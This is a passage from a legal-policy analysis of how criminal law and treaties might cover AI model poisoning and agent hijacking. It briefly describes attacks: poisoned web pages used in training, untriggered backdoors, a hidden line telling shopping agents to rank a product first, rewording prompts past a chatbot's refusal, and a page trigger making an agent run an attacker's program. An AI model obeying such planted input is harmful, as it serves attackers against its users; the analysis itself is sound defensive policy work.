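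The Committee could not use a guidance note to treat publishing a web page as data interference when a developer uses the page to train a new model from scratch. Article 4 of the Budapest Convention doesn't mention inputting data, and the Committee can't add the word. Its work on child abuse material was easier because Article 9 has covered "realistic images" of children since 2001, so there were suitable words to interpret. On 2 June 2026, it issued a joint statement with the committee for the Council of Europe's treaty on the sexual abuse of children. Creating, altering and distributing AI-generated abuse material is a crime under the organisation's conventions, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026).

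A guidance note also can't remove a condition that a party has added. If a state punishes data interference only when it causes serious harm, that state has to change its statute and withdraw its reservation under Article 43 of the Budapest Convention. For a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, these steps might achieve more than a new offence.

### Writing a national offence

A new national offence gives the most certainty at home but, at first, very little help abroad. Suppose ten of the 84 Budapest parties made it a crime to poison a model through one's own website, and no existing offence covered this conduct in the other 74. Both states would punish the conduct in only 45 of the 3,486 possible pairs of parties, or about 1%. If half the parties had the offence, the figure would still be only about a quarter. Attacks aren't spread evenly across those pairs, so a few large states acting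 together could cover a larger share of attacks than of pairs.

Legislatures that have written AI into their criminal law have mostly targeted crimes committed with it. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 created an offence of spreading harmful deepfakes, and lets courts increase a sentence when the offender used AI as an "insidious means". Peru also made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in 2025. The Italian law also authorised the government to draft offences for failing to adopt security measures for AI systems, where the failure endangers lives or national security. Those offences would punish the people responsible for a badly protected system rather than its attacker. A separate offence of poisoning a model or hijacking an agent would be close to unprecedented.

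The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing ready-made wording for a new offence. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities", and it names data poisoning as a threat. This is a security requirement for developers and doesn't create a crime, but a legislature could easily copy the wording into an offence.

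Such an offence would probably cover the website poisoner, who wants to alter a model's outputs, and the developer's training method would no longer matter. But it could also cover an artist who posts Nightshade images, a shop that hides a line telling shopping agents to rank its kettle first, and a customer who rewords a question until a chatbot answers it. The main limit is the phrase "exploiting system vulnerabilities", which is weak because a model's tendency to treat its input as true could count as a vulnerability.

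The word "unauthorised" would protect a tester whom the developer had invited. Its effect is less clear for the Portuguese researcher who has the Canadian wholesaler's consent to attack its agent but only a vague safe harbour from the company that runs the model, since the text doesn't say whose authority counts. A researcher who tests without an invitation would have no protection, so the text covers too much speech. It also covers too little theft, because someone who copies the weights without altering anything would not commit an offence under it.

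English law does not mention AI, but it comes closer to covering the website poisoner. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that the company's implied consent to receive emails did not extend to emails sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue, by analogy, that a developer whose crawler collects public pages has not consented to pages designed to damage its model. The argument is untested, and it would put the artist at risk of prosecution for an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years.

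A narrower draft could make it an offence to plant material without right, intending it to make another person's model cause financial loss, physical injury or the disclosure of private data. It could exempt testers who do no more than necessary and report what they find, and people who alter only their own work and openly forbid its use for training. The offence would cover a web page with a trigger that makes an agent run the attacker's program. It would not cover the artist with a clear notice or the shop with the kettle. It would also leave out a poisoner who only wanted a model to produce gibberish, but that gap seems acceptable.

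Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, propose four criteria for judging cybercrime laws, each based on a different theory. A law should have clear definitions and scope (deterrence), proportionate and consistent penalties (retribution), measures that help victims recover (restorative justice), and a balance between certainty and flexibility (utilitarianism).

The AI Act wording would do badly on the first criterion. A starting point for the second is EU law, which requires a maximum sentence of at least two years for basic data interference and a higher maximum for serious damage. A legislature could likewise reserve long sentences for poisoning that injures people or causes heavy losses.

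The third criterion is easy to overlook and applies particularly well to poisoning. In one of Do and Selvadurai's examples, the city of Baltimore refused to pay an $80,000 ransom in 2019 and spent about $18 million on recovery. A developer that has to retrain a poisoned model could similarly spend far more than the attacker gains, so it needs a way to claim the cost of retraining. Article 34 of the UN convention requires procedures for compensation, but a court order is worth little if the attacker is poor or unidentified.

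The fourth criterion describes a dilemma for legislators but does little to resolve it. A statute that lists known attacks gives fair warning but may miss new ones, while broad wording such as "alter outputs" will cover new attacks but also much innocent behaviour. Do and Selvadurai acknowledge that their model is not a definitive blueprint, and that many developing countries lack the resources to apply parts of it.

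### Negotiating a protocol

A protocol could give many states the same offence. The Budapest parties would almost certainly prefer a protocol to an amendment, because under Article 44 an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. But the Second Protocol is a discouraging precedent, because it is still not in force more than nine years after the Committee agreed to negotiate it.

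The UN General Assembly has already told the committee that drafted the cybercrime convention to negotiate a supplementary protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate", according to UNODC. That mandate does not mention AI, but it does not exclude it either. Under Article 62, the convention needs at least 60 parties before the Conference of the States Parties can consider a protocol for adoption, and it now has three. The Conference must seek consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the text. An adopted protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

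A formal session on the draft protocol is due to run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). EU governments had a draft submission and a paper from the committee's chair to discuss in May 2026. But Tennant reports that states must settle their dispute over the Conference's rules of procedure before they can discuss protocols. Delegates could therefore spend much of the two-week session debating who may speak at future meetings.

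AI developers and security researchers can try to influence the negotiations. Global Partners Digital, which helps civil society follow such talks, recommends written submissions, partly because admission to the talks is uncertain. Organisations without UN consultative status may apply to attend, but member states can object. Registration for the Vienna session closes on 13 January, according to the United Nations.

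Governments that want an AI offence should be careful about seeking it through a protocol. Russia has championed one, and the mandate does not limit what the new offences can cover. A state that proposed a narrow crime of model poisoning might have to bargain with states that wanted crimes of extremism or false information. A vague ban on manipulating what AI systems tell people could be used to punish all of these.
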